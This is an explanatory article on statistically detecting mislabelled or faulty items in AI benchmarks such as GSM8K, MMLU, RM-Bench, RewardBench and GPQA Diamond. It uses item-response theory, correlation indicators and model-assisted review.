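On GSM8K, the psychologist found 16 faulty items that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. If all 16 were among the 50 flagged items, precision was at least 32%. But the two reviews used different standards, since Vendrow and colleagues looked only for bad wording and wrong answer keys, while Truong and colleagues also counted items where the grading program marked correct answers wrong.

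Many of the faults arose when questions were copied from their sources. An econometrics item in MMLU refers to "question 21", which the benchmark doesn't include. In a college chemistry item, a formula from the question became the first answer option and pushed the real options down one place, so the key points to the wrong answer. A Thai grammar item asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but the scanning software misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three, so the right answer is missing from the options.

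Models can score better on some items by misunderstanding them. One AIR-Bench prompt requests a graphic novel character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" is slang for a woman, and the prompt tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang wrote stories about birds and got higher safety scores. An item like this can have negative discrimination even though nobody recorded a wrong answer for it.

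Other items require specialist knowledge to review. A ThaiExam question asks what a doctor should do if the national anthem starts playing while they are running to an emergency. The keyed answer is to keep running but choose a route where nobody can see them. The Thai reviewer explained that people are expected to stand still for the anthem, and that this answer reflects the exam's emphasis on outward conformity. Truong and colleagues count the item as ambiguous because running straight to the emergency is at least as defensible.

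The reviewers can be wrong too. One OpenBookQA item has four options for completing "cold-blooded animals are often": fast, large, hairless or slow. The answer key gives "hairless", but the reviewer changed it to "slow", reasoning that many warm-blooded mammals are hairless. The original answer is better because fish, amphibians and reptiles have no hair, nearly all mammals have some, and plenty of cold-blooded animals are fast. If able models also chose "slow", they disagreed with the key because they shared the reviewer's misconception, not because the item was faulty.

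An MMLU item on football may be similar. According to its key, players' blood lactate is usually lower at the end of a match than at the end of the first half. The medical reviewers saw no physiological basis for this and expected lactate to rise with fatigue. But tired players run less hard, so the key is at least plausible. A sports physiologist would be better placed to decide. Precision is based on the number of items where a reviewer agreed with the flag, and a reviewer who knows that an item has been flagged may be more likely to find fault with it. Mixing in some unflagged items without telling the reviewers would show how large this effect is.

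### Correct answers marked wrong

One flagged GSM8K item asks what Peter pays for 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The answer key correctly gives 7 ($5 plus $2). The grading program compared the last number in a model's response literally with the key, so it accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". The prices in the question have two decimal places, so a model that wrote its answer in the same format was marked wrong.

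This fault is in the test procedure, so a reviewer can't find it by reading the question alone and has to look at the responses. If stronger models use the two-decimal style more often than weaker ones, the question gets a negative correlation for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. The same program also failed to match "3 PM" with "15:00", and it sometimes picked up a number from the end of a response where the model was only restating the question.

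In another flagged item, the key really is wrong. Ben buys a car for $20,000 in 2007, and its price "depreciates at a constant rate of 21% per year". The question asks for the price in 2010. The key takes 21% of the original price, $4,200, subtracts it three times and gets $7,400. But a constant percentage rate normally applies to the current price, so each year leaves 79% of the previous year's value:

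$$20{,}000 \times 0.79^3 \approx 9{,}861$$

A model gets the point by subtracting $4,200 each year, which a model that understands depreciation wouldn't do. The writer made a natural mistake, as the College Board's writers did, but here enough able respondents avoided it for the item to stand out in the answer patterns.

To see whether a model could do part of the reviewing, Truong and colleagues gave the first 100 GSM8K items to o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024. For each item, o1 received the question, the answer key and several models' graded responses. It had to solve the problem, check the wording, look for correct responses marked wrong, and give a short reason for any fault it reported. People then checked its verdicts.

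About 30 of the 100 items were faulty. Of these, roughly 28 (93.3%) had scoring faults, one (3.3%) had ambiguous wording and one (3.3%) had a wrong key. Nearly all the answers marked wrong on these items were therefore correct but in an unexpected format, and were not evidence of what the models believed. A reviewer who picked items at random and counted scoring faults would confirm about three in ten, so flagging improves on random selection only if its precision on GSM8K is higher than that.

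Truong and colleagues report a precision of 98% for o1. This is probably the share of all 100 items that o1 classified correctly, rather than the share of its flags that were right. Only about 30 items were faulty, and one false alarm among 31 flags would reduce the share of correct flags to 97%. In either case, o1 made very few mistakes.

That result may not carry over to other benchmarks, because the arithmetic was easy for o1 and comparing "7" with "7.00" is easier still. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had models check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules for good item writing, such as having only one right answer. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator in 81% of cases, compared with the 74% it would have reached by always answering "no flaw". On a very hard question, a model that checks the key by solving the problem may make the same mistake as the models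 it is checking.

Repaired benchmarks also need checking. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adds distractors written by language models. Balepur and colleagues found that these left some questions with implausible distractors or several right answers.

### A sound item in a minority skill

The argument for non-negative correlations rests on the assumption that one total score describes a model's ability. Suppose instead that a benchmark has 95 algebra items and 5 foreign policy items, all with correct answer keys. Fifty models trained mainly for mathematics answer 80% of the algebra items and 20% of the foreign policy items correctly. Fifty general models answer 60% of the algebra items and 80% of the foreign policy items correctly.

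The mathematics models average 77 points and the general models 61, but the general models are four times as likely to get a foreign policy item right. Each such item therefore has a correlation of about −0.53 with the score on the remaining items. An analyst would rank all five foreign policy items as the most suspect, although nothing is wrong with them.

If the benchmark's mixture changes to 50 algebra items and 50 foreign policy items, with the same models and no change to any question, the general models have the higher totals. The correlation for a foreign policy item becomes about +0.55, and the correlation for each algebra item becomes negative, about −0.20.

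A test that draws on two skills can still have only positive correlations between its items. Truong and colleagues show that this happens if the skills are positively correlated across the models and more of any skill never lowers the chance of success. The example breaks the first condition, because the models that are better at algebra are worse at foreign policy. Hardy and colleagues expect such trade-offs to be minor, because all large language models start by learning to predict internet text, and this shared training may dominate their results. The five-subject MMLU set gives this some support, since the statistics work about as well there as on GSM8K, which covers a single subject.

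Other results show larger departures from a single ability. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method places models and items on a common map. The log odds that model m gets item i right are

$$\theta_m + \beta_i - d(m,i)$$

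where $\theta_m$ is the model's overall performance, $\beta_i$ is the item's easiness and d(m, i) is the distance between them on the map. If a single ability explained the results, the distances would add nothing useful. In a separate analysis of 100 models, adding the map improved predictions of results that the analysts had held back, even after they allowed for each model's performance on particular tasks and answers.

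On the map, items with the same correct answer often lie close together. The clearest case is Web of Lies, a task with 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". The model BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse, so each presumably gave the same answer to every item. If all the models behaved like these two, those that always answered "No" would have slightly higher totals, so every "Yes" item would correlate negatively with the total score. All 122 items would look faulty only because "Yes" was the less common answer. Adding enough models that can do the task, such as one that got over 90% right in both groups, would make the correlations positive again.

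*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports something similar for a deduction task from the older bAbI benchmark, where the models' results sorted the items by which animal was the right answer. On MMLU-Pro, the same analysis found four dimensions that seem to reflect kinds of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation or simple recall. The dimensions did not follow the subjects, so physics items can belong to different ones. This complicates Hardy and colleagues' advice to analyse a mixed benchmark in clusters, for example by topic. An analyst can at least check whether the flagged items share a topic, answer or format. If they do, a minority skill or a response habit may explain the flags, and a reviewer should look at the group together.

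### How many models, and from where

Truong and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with smaller sets of models. With more models, precision among the top 50 items was higher and varied less between random selections. Precision also rose when the models came from more organisations and when the set included larger and newer models. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, with an update every quarter. They had fewer models than this for two of their nine benchmarks, with 41 for AIR-Bench and 40 for ThaiExam.

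Even 80 models is a small sample by the standards of school testing. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.11 with 80 independent respondents and 0.16 with 40. The real uncertainty is greater because models are less independent than students. Many share training data and designs, and therefore make the same errors. Averaging over hundreds of other items doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the same few models produce all the correlations.

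For the MMLU curves in the item-level data paper, the analysts sorted 66 models into six groups of 11 by their score on the other items. On item 496, with a correlation of 0.84, the success rate rose steadily from group to group. On items 55 and 374, where the correlation was near zero or negative, some models that did well on the other items did worse. Because the groups are so small, a single model moves a point on the curve by nine percentage points. The curves are therefore enough reason to read items 55 and 374, but not to remove them.

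A more varied set of models gives better estimates, but it may also include more specialists, such as models tuned for mathematics or for one language. These specialists can make a sound item that tests a minority skill look faulty. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* page provides right-or-wrong results for 180 models on 21,905 items, so anyone can try different selections of models. If an item is suspicious only when the mathematics models are in the set, the mixture of skills is a more likely explanation than a wrong answer key.

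## Preference benchmarks audited with 114 models

Most of the doubtful items in GSM8K and MMLU have an answer that a reviewer can work out or look up. Many newer benchmarks instead test whether a model can tell a better AI response from a worse one. Each item has a prompt and two or more responses, one of which is labelled the best. The respondent is a model acting as a judge, and it gets the point if it picks the labelled response. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes the two-response form as a conversation with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Developers train and test reward models on such pairs. A reward model scores another model's responses during training, so wrong labels can make a chatbot's answers worse.

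The label serves as the answer key, and it can come from people, a rule or another model. In the coding part of the RM-Bench benchmark, the label marks the response whose program passed a set of tests. In part of RewardBench, another benchmark, it marks the response that GPT-4 scored higher.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks with a total of 20,986 items. About 14,600 of the items come from four preference benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench). The rest come from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, two mathematics benchmarks. The respondents were 114 models from 2023 to 2026, including six reward models, and ranged from one with 0.8 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems. To avoid counting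 near-copies twice, they included no two models whose right-or-wrong results had a correlation of 0.8 or more.

### A curve with a floor and a ceiling

The two-parameter IRT model assumes that a sufficiently weak respondent always fails and a sufficiently strong one always succeeds. The four-parameter model drops both assumptions:

$$P(\theta) = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\bigl(a(\theta - b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

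P is now the chance that a model of ability θ picks the labelled response. The floor, c, is that chance for a very weak model, and would be about 0.5 if weak models guess between two responses. The ceiling, d, is that chance for an arbitrarily strong model. Barton and Lord, who published the formula in 1981, added the ceiling because able people sometimes make careless mistakes, which puts d a little below 1.

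A much lower ceiling means even very strong models rarely pick the labelled response. If the ceiling d is below c, the curve falls as ability rises, even though a is positive. For example, with c = 0.5, d = 0.1, a = 2 and b = 0, a model picks the labelled response 49% of the time at θ = −2, 30% at θ = 0 and 11% at θ = 2. The label may be wrong, the responses may be equally good, or the item may be too hard for the best models in the panel.

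Rodriguez and colleagues had already used a ceiling, which they called feasibility, for 161 systems on SQuAD. They set the floor to zero and let the slope a be negative, so a falling curve showed up as a negative slope instead. The question with the most negative slope asked why demand for rentals had decreased, and its answer key was "demand for higher quality housing increased".

### Estimating ability when some labels are wrong

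Finding wrong labels requires a measure of ability, but the usual measure is the score, which depends on the labels. There is also little data per item. A full fit has about 80,000 parameters, and each item's four parameters must be estimated from at most 114 right-or-wrong results. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmarks usually have fewer respondents and far more items than the human tests the standard methods were developed for, and that the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered.

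Land and Bikel therefore fit the model in two stages. They first removed 1,685 items on which every generative model (every model except the six reward models) gave the same answer, and 137 on which the most common answer was invalid or tied. This left 19,164 items.

The first stage estimates only the models' abilities, using the 16,300 items that had a correlation above 0.2 with the models' accuracy on the rest of the same subset. The seven benchmarks have 32 subsets, such as RM-Bench's hard coding pairs. To keep the fit stable, the first stage uses one slope for all items in a subset and fixes c at the guessing rate and d at 1. The second stage holds the abilities fixed and fits each of the 19,164 items separately, including those the first stage left out.

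Without the selection, precision among the 200 most suspicious items falls modestly, from 95% to 92%. Wrong labels were apparently too few or too scattered to distort the ability scale badly.

### Does a rising or a falling curve fit better?

Ranking the items by their fitted ceilings works poorly. The ceiling was above 0.999 for 12,357 items and below 0.001 for 151, so it barely distinguishes the items within either group. The fitting program can also settle on a bad solution. It gave one mislabelled RewardBench 2 item a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, although a falling curve fitted the answers better.

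Land and Bikel instead fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, leaving a, b and c free both times. The first curve can only rise with ability and the second can only fall. The indicator is the difference in fit:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d=0) - \ell(d=1)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to what each model actually did, averaged over the models. Values closer to zero mean a better fit. If Δℓ is positive, the falling curve fits better and the indicator flags the item.

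Suppose 90 models, 30 each at abilities −1, 0 and 1, judge a pair of responses. The table shows how many pick the labelled response when the label is on the better response and when it is on the worse one. The models make the same choices in both cases.

| Ability | Models | Picks match a correct label | Picks match a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 0 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 1 | 30 | 27 | 3 |

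Half of the models match the label in both cases, so p is 0.50. When the label is correct, a rising curve with a = 3.0, b = 0.34 and c = 0.19 passes through all three shares (20%, 40% and 90%), and ℓ is −0.50. The best-fitting falling curve is a flat line at 50%, for which ℓ is −0.69. The indicator is therefore −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19. When the label is wrong, a falling curve fits perfectly, the best-fitting rising curve is flat, and the indicator is +0.19.

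The two values mirror each other because one minus a rising curve with floor c is a falling curve with floor 1 − c:

$$1 - \bigl[c + (1-c)\,\sigma\bigr] = (1-c)(1-\sigma)$$

With abilities held fixed, moving the label to the other response in a pair reverses the sign of Δℓ. A flag means the models' choices would fit a rising curve better if the label were on the other response. If the choices are unrelated to ability, both curves are nearly flat and Δℓ is close to zero.

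Items with four responses lack this symmetry, because a model that rejects the labelled response can pick any of three others. If the strong models all pick the same alternative, it may well be better than the labelled response. If they split, the item may just be hard or have no best response. The indicator uses only whether each model picked the labelled response, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

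In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted an extended version of Bock's nominal response model to the answers of 189 models on 31,554 multiple-choice items. Knowing which wrong option a model prefers, rather than only whether it answers correctly, roughly doubled the information about its ability. In many recent benchmarks, the average item has more than one wrong option that is the most likely answer at some level of ability, like the misconceptions in Sadler's astronomy test. If a panel contains few models beyond that level, the curve for a sound item can fall as ability rises. Land and Bikel suspect that this explains the six GPQA items they flagged.

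### What the indicator found

The indicator flagged 874 items, or 4.6% of those fitted. To measure its precision, Land and Bikel had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classify each item's label as wrong, correct, subjective (both responses were acceptable) or uncertain. They gave it the item, along with up to three strong models' arguments for the labelled response and up to three for the main alternative. They counted all GPQA labels as correct, since judging them requires specialists.

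The table compares the indicator with other ways of ranking the items. GLAD is an older method that estimates graders' ability and items' difficulty together.

| Ranking method | Top 100, wrong labels | Top 200, wrong labels | Top 874, wrong or subjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling indicator (Δℓ) | 98.0% | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement with the label among the ten ablest models | 89.0% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
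| Classifier trained on a, b, c and d | 93.0% | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Low fitted ceiling | 95.0% | 87.0% | 73.8% |
| Low correlation with the rest of the subset | 98.0% | 88.0% | 67.2% |
| GLAD | 94.0% | 81.5% | 67.7% |
| Low slope in the two-parameter model | 95.0% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Disagreement with the label among all models | 80.0% | 73.5% | 66.2% |

The simple correlation ties with the indicator for the first 100 items, so a reviewer with time for only 100 would have gained nothing from IRT. The correlation does worse further down the list, possibly because it measures ability within a subset, and in some subsets many labels are wrong. Ranking items by how many of the ten most able models reject the label puts 183 wrong labels in the top 200, compared with 190 for the indicator. The indicator's advantage is small for a much more complicated method, although the count requires someone to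 choose how many models to include.

The first two columns exclude subjective items from the ranking. A reviewer who read the 200 items with the highest Δℓ would also see subjective ones, so fewer than 95% of those 200 would have wrong labels. The last column is closer to what a reviewer would see, but it counts subjective items as successes.

The indicator also missed roughly two in five of the items that GPT-5.4 labeled wrong or subjective. It flagged about 710 of these items and missed about 550, which were 3% of all unflagged items. Some misses are expected, because models may pick either of two equally good responses regardless of their ability.

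Nearly all the flags (842 of 874) are on preference items, including 596 on RM-Bench. In the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the indicator flagged only 5 of 1,296 items. RM-Bench contains several versions of each original pair, and one bad label can recur in all of them, so some of its flags repeat the same error. This makes the precision figures less certain than the number of items suggests.

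### Fewer models

Land and Bikel ranked the models by ability and repeated the analysis with only every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth model. This made the panel smaller but kept a wide range of abilities. The table gives the precision among the top 100 items, again excluding subjective ones.

| Number of models | 114 | 57 | 29 | 15 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling indicator | 98.0% | 97.0% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 71.0% |
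| Disagreement among the ten ablest | 89.0% | 88.0% | 86.2% | 84.7% | 75.0% |

Halving the panel barely weakens the indicator, which fits Truong and colleagues' advice to use 60 to 80 models. At 15 models the indicator loses nearly all of its advantage, and at seven it does worse than counting how many of the ten ablest models reject the label. (With seven models, the count includes all of them.) The comparison slightly favours the count, because the ablest models were chosen using abilities from the full panel. Even so, a team with results from only a few good models can reasonably skip IRT and start with the items whose labels most of those models reject.

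### Where the bad labels came from

Land and Bikel read more than 500 items with Δℓ above 0.05 and found three recurring sources of trouble. The most common was a mechanical rule for assigning labels. RM-Bench, for example, has a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed formatted version of both a good response and a flawed one. Its hard pairs compare the short version of the good response with the formatted version of the flawed one, to test whether a judge prefers style to substance. The short version is labelled as better no matter how much the shortening removed. One prompt is a request for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The response labelled as better only restates the task in one sentence, without any code, while the rejected response contains a working program.

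The indicator flagged 112 of the 349 hard chat pairs it could fit, or 32%. The judges' instructions may explain some of these flags. Land and Bikel told the generative models to value the "level of detail" in a response, although they also said that length should not affect the judgment. A short but correct response was therefore at a disadvantage for having less detail, a difference that RM-Bench's designers wanted judges to ignore. This hardly matters for a supposed program that contains no code, but it may matter for a brief, accurate answer to a simple question.

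Other labels were wrong because a benchmark copied an error from an earlier one. A calculus problem asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along the curve y = 180 − x²/45 before it hits the ground. The distance is

$$\int_0^{90}\sqrt{1+\left(\tfrac{2x}{45}\right)^2}\,dx \approx 209.1 \text{ metres}$$

MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option question with 198.7 as the key and 209.1 among the distractors. JudgeBench then used the question for a preference pair. The preferred response gives 198.7 and the rejected one gives 202.7. Both are wrong, so switching the label would not fix the item.

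Finally, some items have no single best answer. One MATH item asks for the polar coordinates of the point (−4, 0). Options A and C are both (4, π) and differ only by a space in the underlying code, but the key is C. All 16 MATH items with Δℓ above 0.05 listed the same answer twice. Items with two right answers were hard to detect on the Bangkok medical examinations because able students split between them, but here the able models presumably tended to choose the same copy. If they choose A while weak models guess C a quarter of the time, the share of answers matching the key falls as ability rises, and the indicator flags the item.

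### Twenty-seven items that every generative model missed

On 27 items, all 108 generative models rejected the labelled response. Neither the indicator nor the simpler statistics can score such items, so Land and Bikel read them separately and judged that 22 had wrong labels and five were subjective.

A miss by every model is more informative on a preference pair than on an exam question, because a model choosing at random would still match the pair's label about half the time. Difficulty alone therefore cannot explain 108 misses out of 108. Something about the response labeled worse must lead even the weakest models to choose it.

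The rejected response is often much better than the one labelled as preferred. For example, one prompt asks how to make escargot. The preferred response summarises the recipe in a sentence, while the rejected one gives ingredients, measurements, oven temperature and baking time.

Models from different companies and years can also all disagree with a label because they share a preference for appearance that has nothing to do with the answer. In three of the five subjective items, both responses solve a mathematics problem correctly, and the main difference is that the rejected one has typeset formulas. Every generative model preferred the typeset response.

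Some of the 22 verdicts are also debatable. Four concern versions of one item, which asks for the value of

$$1 + \frac{2}{3 + \frac{4}{5}} = \frac{29}{19}$$

The labelled responses drop the brackets when they copy the expression, but then calculate as if they were there and reach 29/19. Land and Bikel call these labels wrong because the rejected responses copy the expression correctly. A teacher who cared mainly about the result might keep the labels.

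### GPT-5.4 as the referee

The precision figures depend on GPT-5.4's judgments of whether flagged labels are wrong, and GPT-5.4 is a strong model that was also one of the 114. The indicator flags items whose labels conflict with strong models' answers. If strong models share a factual error or a bias toward formatting, GPT-5.4 probably shares it too, and the measured precision will be too high.

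Land and Bikel checked this by repeating the whole analysis without GPT-5.4 in the panel. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.999 with the old one, and precision in the top 100 stayed at 98%, so GPT-5.4's own answers did not drive the ranking. But removing one of 114 respondents could hardly have changed much, and GPT-5.4 was still the referee. As Land and Bikel acknowledge, the check cannot rule out mistakes that GPT-5.4 shares with the other strong models.

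The arguments GPT-5.4 read may also have biased it towards agreeing with the flags. On a flagged item, most of the strongest models reject the label, so the arguments for it may have to come from weaker models. GPT-5.4 could then reject a correct label because the wrong answer was argued better.

Land and Bikel also read flagged items by hand, which provides some independent evidence. They report that GPT-5.4 detected many failures accurately but sometimes defended a label where "subjective" would have been more accurate. One prompt required at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. The labelled response has seven valid ones and the main alternative has eight, but GPT-5.4 upheld the label, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts. Errors like this make the measured precision too low. Land and Bikel do not give a precision based on their own verdicts, and they knew the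 indicator had flagged the items they read.

They were not specialists in every subject either. One RewardBench 2 prompt asks for the first case of religious worship in human history. The labelled response mentions cave art, Neanderthal burials and Göbekli Tepe, a site in Turkey from about 9600 BCE. Almost all strong models prefer a response that starts with burials about 100,000 years ago, and Land and Bikel call the label wrong because those burials are earlier. But a burial with grave goods shows ritual, not necessarily worship, so an archaeologist might defend the label. The models' agreement is poor evidence here because popular writing often blurs the difference between ritual and worship.

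The Stanford AIMS Lab's precision of up to 84% came from human reviewers, and Hardy and colleagues used lists of bad items from earlier reviews rather than one model's verdicts. Both results suggest that the general approach works, but neither confirms the 95% figure, because those items were mostly questions with definite answers. A blind review of preference items by specialists would be a more direct test. It could use the response data on the Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which cover 188 respondents and 1,824 items.

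### A reward model that agreed with the flagged labels

A benchmark score counts agreement with every label, including the wrong ones. Of the 360 labels for RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, 112 were flagged. A judge that rejected all the flagged labels could match at most 248, or 69%. A model with a much higher score must agree with many labels that stronger models reject.

Land and Bikel looked for such models by measuring how often each model agreed with the flagged labels on preference items. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of them, compared with 38% for the other reward models. On the multiple-choice items, no reward model stood out.

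They suggest two explanations. The training data may have included benchmark items or closely related ones. Liu and colleagues, who built the model, drew on 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Or the developers may have tuned their data and chosen among models in ways that suited the public benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues' results complicate the first explanation. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the Llama model scored 86.5%, while the earlier reward models in the comparison scored at most 62.8%. But a second reward model of the same size, built on Qwen3 and trained on the same 26 million selected pairs, scored only 70.1%. Both models were trained on any benchmark items in the data, so contamination alone explains the gap between them only if the Llama model memorised far more of those items.

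Liu and colleagues interpret the Llama model's RM-Bench scores as a sign that it learned to ignore length and formatting, which may also explain its agreement with the flagged labels. Most of the flagged preference labels come from RM-Bench, where the label in hard pairs favors a short response. A judge that ignored style would have a legitimate reason to agree with more of these labels, but not with a label that favors a program returning the wrong result. Measuring the model's agreement separately on plain factual errors would therefore help to distinguish the explanations. Skywork has not released the training data for this generation of models, so outsiders cannot check directly for overlap with the benchmarks.

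## GPQA, where specialists and skilled outsiders disagree

Most of the methods so far estimate ability from the answers, so a batch of wrong keys can distort the estimate. GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A" benchmark, offers a way around this. David Rein and colleagues built it in 2023 from four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and had people from inside and outside each field answer them. They identified specialists by their training, so even if every key had been wrong, the same people would have counted as specialists.

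### How Rein's team tested the questions

People with PhDs or working towards them wrote the questions and explained their answers. Another specialist in the same field answered each question and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it. A second specialist answered the revised version, after which the writer made no further changes. Three outsiders with advanced training in other fields tried each question and could use the web freely. They spent an average of more than half an hour per question, and Rein's team paid large bonuses for right answers.

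This made the questions expensive. A rough budget for one question was two hours of work at nearly $100 an hour, with 30 minutes for the writer, 15 for each specialist and 20 for each outsider. The dataset cost about $120,000.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists chose the answer marked correct 65% of the time and outsiders 34%. Blind guessing would give 25%, so the outsiders scored only nine percentage points above chance, even after spending so much time on the web.

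A specialist who misses the key may simply have slipped. Rein's team read the specialists' comments and found that in a quarter of these cases the specialist described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement gives

$$0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.35 \approx 0.74$$

The other 26% is a rough upper limit on the share of faulty questions in the collection. The true share is probably much lower, because specialists in the same field can know quite different things, and some will have answered a sound question wrong without understanding why.

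### The rule behind Diamond

Most people who test models on GPQA use Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* gives the usual summary of the selection rule, that both specialists chose the key and most of the outsiders did not. Rein's team also accepted questions where one specialist chose the key and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

The rule guarantees that the two groups diverge, because it admits a question to Diamond only if at most one of the three outsiders answered it correctly and every specialist either chose the keyed answer or made a clear mistake. Neither group's original results therefore give a fair human score for Diamond. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, lists 65% as the score of PhD experts on these 198 questions, but that figure comes from the whole collection.

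OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that the company recruited other people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, against 78% for the o1 model, according to a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1*. A drop from the first specialists' scores is normal when questions are selected by those results, because two specialists who both get a hard question right have usually had some luck, and the next specialist may not be as lucky.

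The rule also doesn't require the outsiders to make the same mistake. If three outsiders guess at random and at most one picks the keyed answer, at least two will still agree on a wrong option 56% of the time. All three will agree on a wrong option 6% of the time, which would be 11 of the 198 questions. Three answers are too few to show that outsiders share a misconception about a particular question.

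### Why this is better evidence than a gap in scores

High scorers differ from low scorers in many ways besides knowledge. They may be more careful, more motivated, or more likely to format their answers the way a grading program expects. Any of these differences can distort the statistics for an item whose answer key is wrong, or make a sound item look faulty.

GPQA's outsiders were capable, had good reason to try hard, and could look things up. A chemist counts as a specialist on chemistry questions but an outsider on physics questions, so general talent can't explain much of the gap between the specialists' 65% and the outsiders' 34%. Knowledge of the field is by far the most likely explanation.

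Because we know which respondents trained in the subject, we also know which group to believe. The provisional-key method in the first section could identify that group only if the keys on the other items were trustworthy. The specialists on a Diamond question have studied the subject for years, so when they choose the key and most outsiders don't, the natural explanation is that the question is hard and the key is right.

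For a single question, though, this evidence comes from five people. If the answer key is nonsense and all five people guess, both specialists will match it 1 time in 16, and at least two of the three outsiders will miss it 27 times in 32. The Diamond pattern then appears by luck about 5% of the time.

### When both specialists match a wrong key

The figure of 1 in 16 (¼ × ¼) assumes that the specialists guess independently. Specialists who know the right answer will match a wrong key less often than that. But the writer and the specialists may have learned the same simplified rule from the same textbooks, in which case the specialists will match a wrong key more often.

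Suppose that on a quarter of the questions with wrong keys, every specialist shares the writer's mistake, and on the rest every specialist knows the right answer. Each specialist still matches a wrong key 25% of the time, but both specialists now match it on the same 25% of questions, four times as often as when they guess independently.

The exception for demonstrable mistakes adds to the risk, because a specialist may concede only after seeing the writer's answer. If two specialists guess, the chance that exactly one matches the key is 6 in 16. If the one who missed it conceded in a quarter of those cases, the rate for the whole collection, a wrong key's chance of getting past the specialists would rise from 1 in 16 to 2.5 in 16.

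To estimate how many wrong keys could reach Diamond this way, we can assume that 100 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys (an invented figure) and that specialists and outsiders both match wrong keys 25% of the time. To give the overall figures of 65% for specialists and 34% for outsiders, specialists must then match the correct keys 69% of the time and outsiders 35%. The table applies the short form of the rule.

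| | Questions | Both specialists match the key | Most outsiders also miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound keys | 900 | 434 | 312 |
| Wrong keys, if specialists guess independently | 100 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong keys, if specialists share mistakes as above | 100 | 25 | 21 |

Wrong keys would make up 1.7% of the selected questions in one case and 6.3% in the other, or roughly 3 and 12 of Diamond's 198. Most of the filtering comes from the specialists' answers. Selecting questions that outsiders miss slightly favours wrong keys, because an outsider who finds the true answer to a question with a wrong key is marked wrong.

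Specialists can also choose the keyed answer to a badly written question, because a respondent can guess what the writer meant. One physics question in GPQA asked about the Kraus operators of a quantum state. Kraus operators describe a quantum channel, a process that acts on states, so the wording makes no sense. The first specialist blamed their own careless mistake and said they liked the question, because the answer could be found by checking which option met certain mathematical conditions. The second specialist pointed out the bad wording, but by then the single round of revision was over.

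### Six Diamond questions that strong models miss

Land and Bikel included 165 Diamond questions in their study of 114 models. Their forced-ceiling indicator, Δℓ, is positive when a falling curve fits the models' answers better than a rising one. It flagged six of the Diamond questions (3.6%), compared with 0.4% of the mathematics questions from GSM8K and MATH.

| Question | Key | Leading rival | Δℓ |
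|---|---|---|---|
| What to do before simulating how a drug molecule binds | Combine computer predictions with early laboratory tests | Analyse all forms of the molecule and favour the likeliest | 0.136 |
| Which common errors in genomics are hard to spot | Mismatched reference genomes and wrong ID conversion | The same two, plus inconsistent chromosome names | 0.100 |
| Ratio of silicon atoms in two stars | About 12.6 | About 3.9 | 0.053 |
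| Which molecule has C₃ₕ symmetry | A large molecule of fused rings | Triisopropyl borate | 0.016 |
| What appears first under the microscope in a mouse stem-cell experiment | A red signal in the cytoplasm | A green signal in the same place as the red one | 0.011 |
| Product of a Cope rearrangement, a reaction in organic chemistry | One arrangement of the double bonds | Another arrangement | 0.004 |

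The last three flags are weak. Δℓ is an average over the 114 models, so multiplying it by 114 gives the total difference in log-likelihood. For the Cope rearrangement this total is about 0.46, so the observed answers are only 1.6 times as probable under the falling curve as under the rising one. The ratio is about 6 for the symmetry question and in the hundreds for the star question. These ratios are too high because they treat the models as independent respondents.

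Land and Bikel assumed that GPQA's answer key was correct for every question. They think the weaker models answered almost at random and the stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong answer. GPQA's writers intended the wrong answers to attract non-specialists in the same way.

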